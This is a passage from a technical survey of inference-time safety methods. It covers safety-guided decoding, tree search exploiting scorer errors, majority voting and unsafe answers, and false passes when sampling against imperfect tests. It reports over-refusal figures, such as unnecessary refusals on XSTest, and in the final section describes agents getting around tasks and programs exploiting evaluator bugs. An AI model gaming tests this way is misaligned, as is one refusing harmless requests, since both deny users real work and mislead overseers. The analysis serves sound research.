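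If none of the new blocks stays within the budget, InferenceGuard draws another set and bans the tokens that appeared at the same positions in the failed blocks, which forces different wording. This seems to help a great deal. On Alpaca, beam search with 128 candidates and the budget rule produced safe answers 59% of the time, while InferenceGuard without its critic reached 88% with the same number of candidates. But the forced wording can be clumsy. One refusal in the paper includes the words "this type conversation might have dangerous implications towards reality".

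Raising the temperature is another way to find different answers, but it may also reduce the share of safe candidates. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) notes that earlier research found that changing the temperature and similar settings can greatly increase the rate of harmful answers from safety-trained models.

If InferenceGuard finds no acceptable candidate after two rounds, it continues with the best of the failed ones rather than refusing. A developer could instead return a fixed refusal whenever the best score is too low. That would stop harmful answers that the scorer detects, but it would also block harmless ones that the scorer scores too low.

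### The cost in helpfulness and refusals

An answer can get a good safety score and still be useless. In one comparison by Ji and colleagues, a method called ARGS picked each token with the help of the cost model but without a helpfulness score. The share of Alpaca's answers that were safe rose from 29% to 82%, but the average reward fell from 6.15 to 0.19, and many of the answers were ungrammatical fragments. InferenceGuard, which also scores helpfulness, raised the average reward to 6.81 on Alpaca and from 5.83 to 10.27 on Beaver. However, the reward model that measured these gains had also guided the search.

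Averages like these don't show how often a safety search changes an answer that was safe to begin with. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, found a way to limit such unnecessary changes. After every token, their method estimates the chance that the finished answer will be safe if the model continues as usual. It accepts only tokens that keep this chance at or above a threshold c. If a share s of the base policy's answers to a prompt are safe, the method changes at most this share of them:

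c / (1 − c) × (1 − s) / s

To see why, suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are safe and the threshold is 20%. Among answers whose estimated chance of being safe drops below 20% at some point, at most one in five turns out to be safe, so this group has at least four unsafe answers for every safe one. Only 100 answers are unsafe, so the group contains at most 25 safe ones, or 2.8% of the 900.

If only 10% of the answers are safe, the formula gives 225%, which is above 100% and so sets no limit. In general, the formula sets no limit for prompts where the safe share is at or below the threshold, and these prompts have the most unsafe answers for a safety search to avoid.

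The formula also requires accurate estimates, and a trained scorer makes errors. Einbinder and colleagues therefore use answers already known to be safe to adjust the threshold, so that the method changes no more than a chosen share of them. On three datasets, their method raised the share of harmless answers from 84% to 93.5%, from 76% to 93.5% and from 86% to 92.5%. These gains came at settings that allowed the method to change up to 45%, 85% and 65% of safe answers, respectively, and the actual rates closely followed those limits.

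The researchers found no significant loss of helpfulness on answers that were already safe. However, the same Llama model labelled the scorer's training data and judged the results, so the scorer may have learned that model's biases as well as its safety criteria. The method also has no built-in refusal. If every token it draws scores below the threshold, it uses the highest-scoring one and continues.

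Refusals of harmless requests remain the least studied drawback of search. Qiu and colleagues tested SAFFRON-1 only on harmful prompts, so their results don't show how often it would refuse an ordinary question. They did compare some of its replies with those of a model that other researchers had trained to resist the same attack. That model opened 77% of its replies with the same refusal sentence, while SAFFRON-1's refusals were more varied and sometimes offered help, such as suggesting a crisis hotline to a user who asked about suicide.

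Zhang and colleagues used XSTest, a benchmark that contains both harmful requests and harmless ones that sound alarming, but they tested only the harmful ones. A model that refused every request would therefore have scored 100%. Their helpfulness results make such blanket refusal unlikely, but they can't rule out a modest rise in unnecessary refusals.

*Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) reports that SafeInfer raised Llama 2's rate of unnecessary refusals on XSTest from 17.8% to 20.1%. SafeInfer is a related method that adjusts the model's internal activations and token choices without searching over alternatives. A safety search could do better or worse, depending on how often its scorer mistakes alarming words for harmful requests. If the scorer made that mistake for every direct answer, drawing more candidates would not help, because any refusal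 among them would win.

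## Does tree search exploit a scorer's errors more than independent sampling does?

Best-of-N sampling uses scores only to choose among finished answers. Tree search also scores unfinished ones, so a scorer's mistake can determine which answers the model writes. In maths experiments, tree search tends to beat independent sampling when the system draws few candidates, but it often loses that advantage as the number grows. It is much less clear whether the same errors also produce more harmful content.

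### How one bad score removes every good answer

Take the parent's question about paracetamol syrup again. The right dose is 12.5 ml, and a model that misreads the label as 5 mg per ml answers 60 ml. Suppose the model writes four first steps, and the scorer likes short, confident statements:

| First step | Score for the step | Dose if finished | Score for the finished answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 120 mg in 5 ml is 24 mg per ml | 0.70 | 12.5 ml | 0.90 |
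| B: The child needs 20 × 15 = 300 mg | 0.75 | 12.5 ml | 0.90 |
| C: The syrup contains 5 mg per ml | 0.85 | 60 ml | 0.10 |
| D: Each ml holds 5 mg | 0.80 | 60 ml | 0.10 |

Best-of-4 finishes all four answers and returns 12.5 ml. Beam search keeps the two best first steps, C and D, and extends each twice. Unless the model corrects the misreading, all four answers are 60 ml, and the parent gets one of them even though the scorer rates it at 0.10. Both methods use the same flawed scorer, but beam search uses it to discard partial answers before they contain a dose.

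### How errors add up over many steps

A long answer gives the search many chances to make this mistake. Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, call a branch viable if it can still lead to a correct answer. If the search has a chance of at least δₜ of losing its last viable branch at step t, the chance that it still has one at the end is at most

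(1 − δ₁)(1 − δ₂) … (1 − δ_T)

where T is the number of steps. With a 2% risk at every step, the search fails 18% of the time over 10 steps and 45% of the time over 30.

Keeping more branches lowers the risk of discarding every good branch at a given step. Suppose a step has 12 bad branches, each with an independent 10% chance of outscoring every good one. A search that keeps only the top branch has a 72% chance of losing all the good ones, because a single high-scoring bad branch is enough. A search that keeps four loses them all only if at least four bad branches outscore every good one, which has a 2.6% chance of happening.

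That second figure assumes that the scorer's errors are independent, but similar branches often share an error, as C and D do. In the extreme case, where the scorer overrates either all 12 bad branches or none of them, a search that keeps four branches still goes wrong 10% of the time at each step. Over ten steps, it has a 65% chance of going wrong at least once, compared with 23% if the errors are independent.

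Errors also build up in methods that pick the next step at random, with better-scoring steps more likely, instead of keeping only the best. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model writes the letters a, b and c with equal probability, and a text is acceptable if it contains no c. The scorer is accurate except that it slightly overrates every text that ends in a. If it overrates them by 10%, the method picks a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. In a text of ten letters, this raises the chance of six or more a's from 38% to 44%. In a text of 1,000 letters, the chance of at least 512 a's rises from 23% to 78%.

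Rohatgi and colleagues propose a method that sometimes deletes the latest step and tries again. They prove that, for a broad class of scorer errors, this keeps the distortion from growing with the length of the text. Deleting helps because a score can arrive too late to guide the choice of a step but early enough to undo it. On the parent's question, a search that could go back could use the score of 0.10 for a 60 ml answer as a reason to delete a step and try again.

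### Scores are less reliable early in an answer

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compared search methods on 23 sets of maths problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct generated the answers, and a process reward model from the same family scored them.

| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 72.7% | 82 million |
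| Beam search, 4 branches | 71.9% | 210 million |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 894 million |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% | 652 million |

Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search used far more compute than best-of-N without improving accuracy. The differences between the first three methods were not statistically significant, so this test doesn't show that either search method is less accurate than best-of-N. One problem set accounts for Monte Carlo tree search's entire shortfall, where the method scored 31.7% and best-of-8 scored 74.0%. Without that set, the two methods average 73.0% and 72.6%.

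Greedy best-first search always extends the highest-scoring branch anywhere in the tree, so it depends on early scores more than the other methods do. It reached a finished answer only 53% of the time, which explains much of its low accuracy.

The correlation between an answer's score and whether it turned out to be correct was about 0.5 near the end of the answer but only about 0.37 ten steps earlier. It was generally weaker still on problems unlike those in the scorer's training data. The study's implementation of Monte Carlo tree search used only the scores of finished answers, which may be why it held up better than greedy best-first search.

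### Guided search falls behind as the number of answers grows

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that pruning loses good answers. It measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished answer is correct. Coverage is the equivalent of exposure for correct answers instead of unsafe ones. It doesn't show how often a system would return the correct answer, because a scorer or a vote still has to select it.

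Yu and colleagues fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, and compared beam search with repeated independent sampling. One scorer predicted whether each step was correct, and another predicted whether the branch would end in a correct answer. With the step scorer on grade-school problems, beam search was more than 20 percentage points ahead when each method produced one finished answer. It had fallen behind by 16 answers, and trailed by about 5 points at 32.

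Beam search led early partly because it generated more candidates. For each finished answer, it chose the best of eight candidates at every step, while independent sampling drew a single answer. Beam search still had this advantage when it later fell behind, which makes the deficit more striking.

On competition problems the deficit was larger. The table shows beam search's lead in coverage for DeepSeekMath, in percentage points, where a negative number means that independent sampling did better:

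| Difficulty | Step scorer, 1 answer | Step scorer, 32 answers | Success scorer, 1 answer | Success scorer, 32 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | 8.5 | −11.6 | 11.6 | −3.1 |
| Level 2 | 18.9 | −24.4 | 23.0 | −6.0 |
| Level 3 | 12.1 | −42.5 | 21.3 | −15.6 |
| Level 4 | 13.5 | −43.8 | 17.7 | −19.3 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | 2.5 | −37.8 | 7.0 | −23.9 |

When the training data excluded Level 5 problems, the success scorer's deficit on them grew from 23.9 to 32.8 points.

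To find the cause, the researchers looked at problems that beam search failed to solve with the success scorer. They finished each partial answer several times and counted it as valid if any attempt reached the correct result. In 77% to 89% of the failures, the search had generated valid branches at some step and then dropped them all. In the rest, the model had failed to write a valid branch. When the researchers replaced the strict ranking with a nearly random choice, the search kept a valid branch about 6 percentage points more often on competition problems. A random choice probably does better on this measure because it spreads the surviving branches across different lines of reasoning.

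### Why an earlier study found the opposite pattern

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) found signs of overoptimization in beam search. The experiment used a version of Google's PaLM 2 on 500 competition maths problems, with budgets of up to 256 answers. Beam search clearly beat best-of-N at small budgets but often fell below it at large ones, which the researchers attributed to exploitation of the scorer. A version that looked up to three steps ahead before scoring each branch generally did worst at a given budget.

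"Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters" split problems into five groups by how often the model solved them without search. In the two easiest groups, beam search became less accurate as the budget grew, while best-of-N did not. Beam search consistently beat best-of-N in the next two groups, and no method made much progress in the hardest.

Most of the conflict with Yu and colleagues probably comes from what each study measured. Yu and colleagues measured coverage, while Snell and colleagues measured the accuracy of the answer the system returned. If independent sampling finds one correct answer among 32 on a hard problem, this counts as a success for coverage, but a flawed scorer may well select one of the 31 wrong answers. Beam search could miss more of these rare correct answers and still return a correct answer more often. The studies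 also used different models and scorers, and defined difficulty differently.

The accuracy results from Snell and colleagues are more relevant to a user who sees one answer. Coverage matters more when a reliable check follows the search, such as a program that tests a proof, because the check can only find a correct answer if the search has kept one.

### Wider beams help only with a good scorer

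*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, December 2025) reported that wider beams lowered accuracy or failed to raise it on maths contest problems and graduate-level science questions. For the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, accuracy dropped sharply once the beam held more than two branches. It dropped less sharply for Qwen3-235B-Instruct and DeepSeek-Chat, which have no special training for reasoning. For GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B, it stayed level or declined.

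With eight branches, beam search did worse than a majority vote among eight independent answers in 24 of 28 comparisons, tied in two and did better in two. The largest gap was for Qwen3-235B-Instruct on the 2024 contest, where beam search solved 33% of the 30 problems and voting solved 83%. Some contest sets had only 15 problems, so the individual figures are rough.

These searches used no trained scorer. They kept the branches that the model itself considered most probable, so the results don't show what happens with a process reward model. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* makes that comparison directly. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions from ten subjects, including medicine, and changed only the scorer:

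| Model | Model's own probabilities, 1 branch | 4 branches | Process reward model, 1 branch | 4 branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% | 71.4% | 71.7% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7% | 54.3% | 59.2% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4% | 38.5% | 42.3% | 51.2% |

So a wider beam isn't harmful in itself. The experiment stopped at four branches, however, so it doesn't show whether the gains would last with wider beams. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, independent sampling overtook beam search at 4 answers in one setting and by 16 in another. The paper also estimates the largest useful pool at each step:

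n = 1 + exp( Δ² / (2σ²) )

Here Δ is the difference in quality between correct and incorrect branches, and σ is the size of the scorer's random errors. The limit is about 16 candidates when Δ is 2.33 times σ, and about 2 when Δ is half of σ. The formula is pessimistic because it assumes that a pool of any size contains exactly one correct branch. If the share of correct branches stayed constant, random errors of equal size could not make selection worse than a random pick. The losses for Llama and Mistral therefore suggest that, in addition to random noise, the models' own probabilities sometimes favoured wrong steps.

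A developer can look for warning signs, such as near-tied scores, without knowing the correct answers. When candidates for biology questions were scored by Mistral's own probabilities, the top two were within 0.1 of each other in 44% of selections, so small errors could easily decide which one ranked higher.

Trained scorers also vary a lot in how well they guide search. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), search with Llama-3.1-8B improved markedly with more computation under two families of process reward model, but did worse than majority voting under two others. Search tended to do better than best-of-N for small models and worse for large ones.

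### Keeping the branches different

If similar branches share a scorer's errors, a search can protect itself by keeping branches that differ. Joo and Klabjan choose the set of branches with the highest value of

total score − B √( total similarity )

The total similarity is the sum of each branch's similarity to every branch in the set, including itself, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. A higher weight B means less trust in the scorer. In the paracetamol example, branches C and D have a total score of 1.65. They are nearly identical, so their total similarity is about 4, and with a weight of 0.5 their value is about 1.65 − 0.5√4 = 0.65. Branches B and C have a slightly lower total score, 1.60, but if they are unrelated their total similarity is only 2, and their value is 1.60 − 0.5√2 = 0.89. The search therefore keeps branches B and C and can still reach 12.5 ml.

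On 500 competition problems, this rule beat ordinary beam search by 0.6 to 4.4 percentage points, depending on the model and budget. The paper's headline gains of 17% to 35% are relative improvements and depend heavily on contest sets of 30 problems. In a test on 100 problems, the researchers added random noise to the scores. At one noise level, ordinary beam search lost 12.7% of its accuracy, while the version with varied branches lost 1.4%.

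*Less Diverse, Less Safe* (Nahin, Askari and colleagues, 2026) found that best-of-N and Monte Carlo tree search returned unsafe answers more often when the candidate pool was less varied. This finding doesn't establish that narrowing the pool by pruning has the same effect.

### Would tree search return more harmful content?

The maths experiments show that errors in scoring unfinished answers can make a search lose correct answers. This is directly relevant to dangerous errors such as a wrong dose, which is dangerous whatever caused it. Extending the finding to harmful content is an inference, because the experiments included no harmful requests.

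The inference is plausible if the process scorer rewards helpfulness. Suppose a model begins to comply with a harmful request in 10% of its first steps, and the scorer always ranks complying above refusing. A beam search generates 16 first steps, keeps the top four and extends each of them four times. There is an 81% chance that at least one of the 16 complies, in which case its four continuations take all four places in the next round and no refusals remain. Even a perfect safety filter at the end would then have no safe answer to return. With 16 independent answers, the same filter would almost always find a refusal.

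A scorer that measures safety could instead fill the beam with refusals. But in the SAFFRON-1 comparison, the standard tree searches returned harmful answers more often than best-of-N did. They also spent much of their computation on scoring, so scorer errors may not be the reason. The limits that Wachi and colleagues proved apply only to independent samples, so they don't show whether tree search exploits scorer errors more.

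An experiment could separate these explanations by running best-of-N and beam search on the same harmful requests, with the same model and process scorer. It would need to compare the methods at equal total computation and again at equal numbers of finished answers, with a judge unrelated to the scorer labelling the answers. The researchers would also complete a sample of the branches that beam search dropped, as Yu and colleagues did for maths, to see how many would have led to safe answers. Scorer error would be the likely cause if wider beams more often dropped every safe branch and returned more harmful answers, but best-of-N with the same scorer did not return more harmful answers.

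## Does majority voting make answers safer?

Majority voting returns the most common final answer, so it avoids the learned-scorer errors that can make best-of-N sampling and tree search fail. But it makes the model's most common answer more likely to be returned, whether or not that answer is safe. In tests on multiple-choice questions, voting has usually raised accuracy a little and barely changed the rate of dangerous errors. Withholding an answer when samples disagree has been more useful.

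### How a vote changes the unsafe rate

Suppose that every answer to a prompt is either safe or unsafe, and that 40% of single samples are unsafe. A system that takes 21 votes returns an unsafe answer if at least 11 of them are unsafe. With independent samples, the chance of that is

Σ C(21, k) × 0.4ᵏ × 0.6²¹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 11 to 21

which is about 17%. If 60% of single samples are unsafe, the same calculation gives about 83%.

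| Unsafe rate per sample | 5 votes | 21 votes | 101 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 0.0001% | Practically 0% |
| 40% | 32% | 17% | 2% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 68% | 83% | 98% |

More votes push a prompt's unsafe rate towards 0% if it starts below 50%, and towards 100% if it starts above 50%. An average over many prompts can hide this. If 90 prompts have an unsafe rate of 10% and another 10 have a rate of 60%, the average is 15%. With 21 votes, the average falls to about 8%, but the rate for those 10 prompts rises to 83%.

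When there are more than two possible answers, a dangerous one can win with well under half of the votes. Suppose a model answers the parent's question about paracetamol with a dangerous 60 ml in 35% of samples, 12.5 ml in 25%, and the harmless roundings 12 ml and 13 ml in 20% each. With 1,000 votes, 60 ml wins more than 99.9% of the time because it is the most common answer. If the system counted the three harmless doses as one answer, they would have 65% of the votes and would almost always win. So the result can depend on how the system decides whether two answers are the same.

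### Multiple-choice questions about safety

*SafeLawBench* (Cao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested voting on 24,860 multiple-choice questions. The questions are based mainly on legal material from mainland China and Hong Kong, and cover subjects such as domestic violence, housing and privacy. Each of 20 models answered every question five times, and its most common choice counted as its final answer.

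Majority voting improved average accuracy for 18 of the 20 models. The only clear decline was 0.6 percentage points for Vicuna-13B, the least accurate model at about 30%. Models that already gave nearly the same answer every time, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, hardly changed. Vicuna-7B, whose answers varied the most, gained the most. Its accuracy on employment questions rose from 46.3% to 52.6%. Voting can improve accuracy that starts below 50% when a question has several options, because the correct option only needs more votes than each wrong one.

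These questions test knowledge of safety rules rather than safe behavior. A model can correctly pick the option that says phishing is illegal and still write a phishing email when asked. The scoring also counts a refusal as a wrong answer, so a vote that replaces an occasional refusal with the correct letter raises the score, even though replacing a refusal with an answer would be a failure if the request were harmful.

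Rankings also changed with the format. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first on the multiple-choice questions and DeepSeek-R1 fourth, but DeepSeek-R1 came first when the models wrote full answers to legal questions. Those questions still tested legal knowledge, so the results don't show how the models would respond to harmful requests either.

### Dangerous errors in radiology

A clinical experiment comes closer to measuring harm because it separates dangerous mistakes from harmless ones. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions in text form. Before any model answered, a radiologist labelled each option by what could happen if a doctor acted on it. A high-risk error is a wrong answer that could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement.

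Dangerous overconfidence is a wrong and clinically risky answer that the model gives very consistently. The researchers measure consistency as

1 − H / log(m + 1)

where H is the entropy of the votes, a measure of how spread out they are, and m is the number of options. The extra 1 allows for invalid responses. An error counts as dangerously overconfident if this value is at least 0.80. With 20 votes on a four-option question, a split of 18 to 2 gives 0.798 and just misses the threshold, so at least 19 votes must agree.

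Eight models answered the questions under three conditions. The study compared one greedy answer with a majority vote among 20 samples. For two expensive DeepSeek models, the vote used five samples for one and three for the other.

| Information given with the question | Accuracy: one answer | Accuracy: vote | High-risk errors: one answer | High-risk errors: vote | Dangerous overconfidence: vote |
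|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3% | 80.0% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.9% |
| Expert explanation with a distracting sentence | 94.5% | 94.6% | 2.8% | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Text retrieved from a radiology reference site | 80.8% | 81.2% | 7.4% | 6.9% | 4.8% |

Across the 24 combinations of model and condition, the average change was below half a percentage point on every metric. High-risk errors fell from 9.4% to 9.1%, a difference of less than one question per model. The experiment doesn't show whether voting changed dangerous overconfidence, because measuring it takes repeated samples and there is therefore no figure for single answers.

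Voting had little effect because the samples rarely disagreed. With no added information, the average sample was correct 79.8% of the time and the majority vote 80.0%. About three quarters of the high-risk errors that remained after voting were dangerously overconfident, so drawing more samples would be unlikely to correct them.

Wind and colleagues also found that, on average, votes among three different models did no better than the best of the three, although different models might be expected to make different mistakes. When the models received no added information, all three picked the same wrong option on 5.9% of questions.

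The absolute rates depend on who labels the options. A second radiologist agreed with only about 60% of the high-risk labels. The comparison between single answers and majority votes is less sensitive to the choice of labeler, since both were scored with the same labels.

### When voting backfires

Majority voting should lower accuracy most on questions that a model usually gets wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested this on 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered every question 64 times. Compared with a single sample, a vote among 64 lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

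The average can rise even when most questions get worse, because the gains can be larger than the losses. A correct answer that loses the vote has a share below about 50%, so a question can lose at most about 50 points. A correct answer can win with a share just above 25%, so a question can gain almost 75 points. The largest losses in the experiment were 47 and 46 points, and the largest gains were 66 and 70.

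The share of questions harmed makes voting look worse than it was, since a drop from 2% to 0% counts the same as a 47-point drop. Llama's results are also weak evidence, because its accuracy was barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

*When Self-Consistency Hurts* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a greedy answer with a vote among five samples. It tested even smaller models, with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, each at full precision and in a compressed version. Across eight tests of 200 maths problems each, voting turned a correct answer into a wrong one on 3% to 10.5% of problems, and a wrong answer into a correct one on 4% to 12.5%.

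Voting lowered overall accuracy in only one test, from 12.5% to 9.5%. In that single run, voting hurt accuracy on 14 problems and improved it on 8, so the drop could easily be due to chance.

Five samples contained an average of 3.0 to 4.2 different answers, depending on the model. When voting did harm, the winning answer had at most two of the five votes in 80% to 90% of cases, and the correct answer was among the samples but lost in 42% to 67% of cases. A developer could avoid some of this harm by keeping the greedy answer when the winning answer has few votes, though Yang and colleagues didn't test that rule.

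### Agreement as a reason to abstain

A system can also use the votes to decide whether to answer at all. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, compared this use with ordinary voting for agents, which are models that carry out a task in several steps using tools. The agents searched for documents, read them and answered 200 questions that required combining facts. Each of the four models attempted every question 10 times, and the results for groups of three runs were:

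| Model | One run: accuracy | Vote of three: accuracy | All three agree: accuracy | All three agree: questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Majority voting added at most 2 points. Answering only when all three runs agreed added 6 to 14 points for three of the four models. Mehta's explanation is that an early wrong step commits an agent to a bad path, so its errors tend to repeat.

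The agreement rule leaves many questions unanswered. Out of 100 questions, GPT-5 with voting alone gives about 80 correct answers and 20 wrong ones. With the agreement rule, it gives about 49 correct answers and 7 wrong ones, so the rule withholds more than two correct answers for each wrong answer it prevents. That could be worthwhile for questions about medicine doses if a pharmacist can take over, but it would be a poor choice for everyday questions.

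Checking for agreement can't detect errors that a model makes every time. Models behaved consistently but answered incorrectly on between 5.5% and 10% of Mehta's questions. In the radiology experiment, models that received no added information made 9.1 high-risk errors per 100 questions. A system that withheld every answer with a consistency below 0.80 would still have returned 6.9 of those errors.

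Agreement among samples predicted correctness especially poorly on the hard science questions. When at least 75% of Qwen's samples agreed, the most common answer was correct 52.5% of the time. For Llama the figure was 28.6%, slightly below its accuracy on questions where its samples agreed least. Bahuguna found no explanation for this.

Larger models also repeat their errors. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance questions in several versions, such as with the options reordered or the question paraphrased. Of the wrong answers, 60% had a consistency score of at least 0.8, and 77.7% of those were identical in every version. Withholding the less consistent answers would have reduced the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8% and left about 90% of the questions answered. This test measured agreement across versions of each question,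 so repeated samples of one prompt might give different figures.

### Why harmful requests have no natural vote

Replies to an open-ended request, such as one for a phishing email, rarely match word for word, so a majority vote needs another way to group them. Comparing only part of each reply can favour refusals. If 30% of replies end in the same stock refusal and the other 70% are harmful emails with different endings, a vote on the endings returns a refusal. If a judge instead sorts the same mix of replies into refusals and harmful answers first, a vote among 21 replies returns a harmful email about 97% of the time.

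Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, found signs of this effect when they used majority votes as a training reward. Because training changes the model, their results don't show what a vote would do at inference time. Their system compared only the last token of each reply, and refusals tended to end alike while harmful replies varied. Training usually strengthened the model's more common behaviour, but it strengthened refusals more. One small model gave harmful replies to 74% of one set of adversarial prompts before training and to none afterwards, which fits this explanation.

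A judge that sorts replies by meaning avoids such accidents, but the choice of categories affects the result. *The Instability of Safety* sorted replies into refusals, partial answers and full answers. Four models responded to 876 harmful prompts 20 times each, at several temperatures, and 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model, drew replies in more than one category. One request for harmful instructions drew 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 full answers. A partial answer would win a three-way vote. In a two-way vote, counting partial answers as unsafe would give an unsafe majority of 17 to 3, while counting them as safe would give a safe majority of 12 to 8.

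Using a judge also brings back the learned scorer that voting was supposed to avoid. If the judge is accurate, voting can discard safe candidates that the judge has already identified. At an unsafe rate of 60%, a vote among 21 candidates fails 83% of the time, while a system that returns any candidate the judge considers safe would fail only about 0.002% of the time.

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, propose a way to use agreement on long answers without a judge. It compares the probabilities that several models give to the same text. The system picks one of k models at random, draws an answer from it, and accepts the answer with probability

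(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities)

where s is the number of models that the developer assumes are safe. If the system rejects the answer, it tries again, and after R attempts it abstains. Suppose there are three models and s is 2. If all three give an answer the same probability, the system always accepts it. If the model that wrote it gives it a probability of one in 1,000 and the other two give it one in a million, the system accepts it only 0.3% of the time.

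The chance of returning an unsafe answer is at most R times the average unsafe rate of the s safest models. With R = 10 and an average rate of 0.01%, the limit is 0.1%. The system works without identifying which models are safe or defining what makes an answer unsafe. But the guarantee helps little if an adversarial prompt works on most of the models, and Kalai and colleagues note that many such prompts do. They tested the method on simulated distributions and image generation, and warn that even harmless language models might seldom give similar probabilities to the same long text. In that case the system would often abstain on ordinary questions.

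## Does search find ways to pass tests without doing the task?

Tests that a program can run aren't affected by a confident tone, which makes them seem safer than a learned scorer or a vote, but they have gaps. A system that keeps trying until something passes will sometimes return an answer that passes only because of a gap. Some of these answers are mistakes that pass by luck, and others come from agents that get around the task instead of doing it. Both make up a larger share of the accepted answers when correct solutions are rare.

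### How a 1% error rate becomes 91%

Suppose a system samples answers to one problem until one of them passes a test. Let α be the share of samples that are correct, and let ε be the test's false-positive rate, the chance that it accepts a wrong answer. If the test accepts every correct answer, one sample passes with probability α + (1 − α)ε. The share of accepted answers that are false is therefore

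(1 − α) ε / ( α + (1 − α) ε )

With a false-positive rate of 1%, the formula gives:

| Correct samples | False share of accepted answers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1% |
| 10% | 8% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 91% |

In the last row, 100,000 samples contain 100 correct answers and 99,900 wrong ones. The test accepts all 100 correct answers and 999 of the wrong ones, so 999 of the 1,099 accepted answers are wrong.

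The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula. For a single problem, the first accepted answer is equally likely to be false whether it comes on the first attempt or the thousandth. More attempts only make it more likely that the system returns something. Across many problems, though, the false share does rise, because the easy problems pass early and the later passes come from hard ones. Take 100 problems, of which 90 have a solve rate of 50% and 10 have a solve rate of 0.1%:

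| Attempts per problem | Problems that pass | Really solved | Falsely passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.6 | 45.0 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 91.0 | 89.1 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 96.7 | 89.7 | 7.0 |
| 1,000 | 100.0 | 90.0 | 10.0 |

Going from 10 attempts to 100 adds nearly 6 passes, but about 90% of them are false. A developer who looked only at the pass rate would overestimate the improvement.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan made this argument in *Inference Scaling fLaws* (2024). Resampling cannot lower the chance that an accepted answer is false, so an imperfect test limits accuracy even with unlimited computation. On two coding benchmarks with limited tests, they found that weaker models produced false positives more often, so no number of attempts let a weak model match the single-answer accuracy of a sufficiently strong one. They also found that the best number of attempts can be below 10 if a false answer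 is worse than no answer. In the example above, the best number is 7 per problem if one false answer does as much harm as five correct ones do good.

### Rechecking answers that took several attempts

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, use the same formula and tested its main prediction on maths problems. They grouped the problems by how many attempts it took before an automatic verifier accepted a solution, then had human experts and two language models recheck a random sample of the accepted solutions. The table shows the share that each evaluator judged to be false:

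| Evaluator | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 28.0% | 35.0% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen-32B | 11.8% | 18.4% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.6% |

All three evaluators found more false positives among the solutions that took longer to find, as the formula predicts, but they differed widely on how many there were. A developer using the larger Qwen model to audit accepted answers would have found only about a quarter of the false positives that people found.

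The human figures probably include many solutions that reach the right final number through faulty reasoning, which the paper calls lucky guesses. Such a solution would not harm a parent who only needs the dose, but it might harm a student who learns the method from it. Rao and colleagues were collecting training data rather than serving users, but the selection step is the same in both cases.

A second experiment deliberately replaced 20% of the reference answers with "0", so the verifier rewarded a wrong answer on those problems. With 2 samples per problem, the system found a solution ending in "0" for 4.3% of these problems. With 16 samples, it found one for 28.1%. Independent draws alone would produce about this increase. If two draws succeed 4.3% of the time, each has a 2.2% chance, and sixteen succeed about 30% of the time. The model therefore needed only more tries, and didn't have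 to work out that the key was wrong.

### Programs that exploit their evaluator

Some systems build on earlier outputs instead of drawing repeatedly from the same distribution. In program search, a language model writes programs, an evaluator scores them, and the best ones become starting points for the next round. If a program scores high by exploiting a bug in the evaluator, it becomes a starting point too, and the search refines the exploit as readily as it would refine a good idea.

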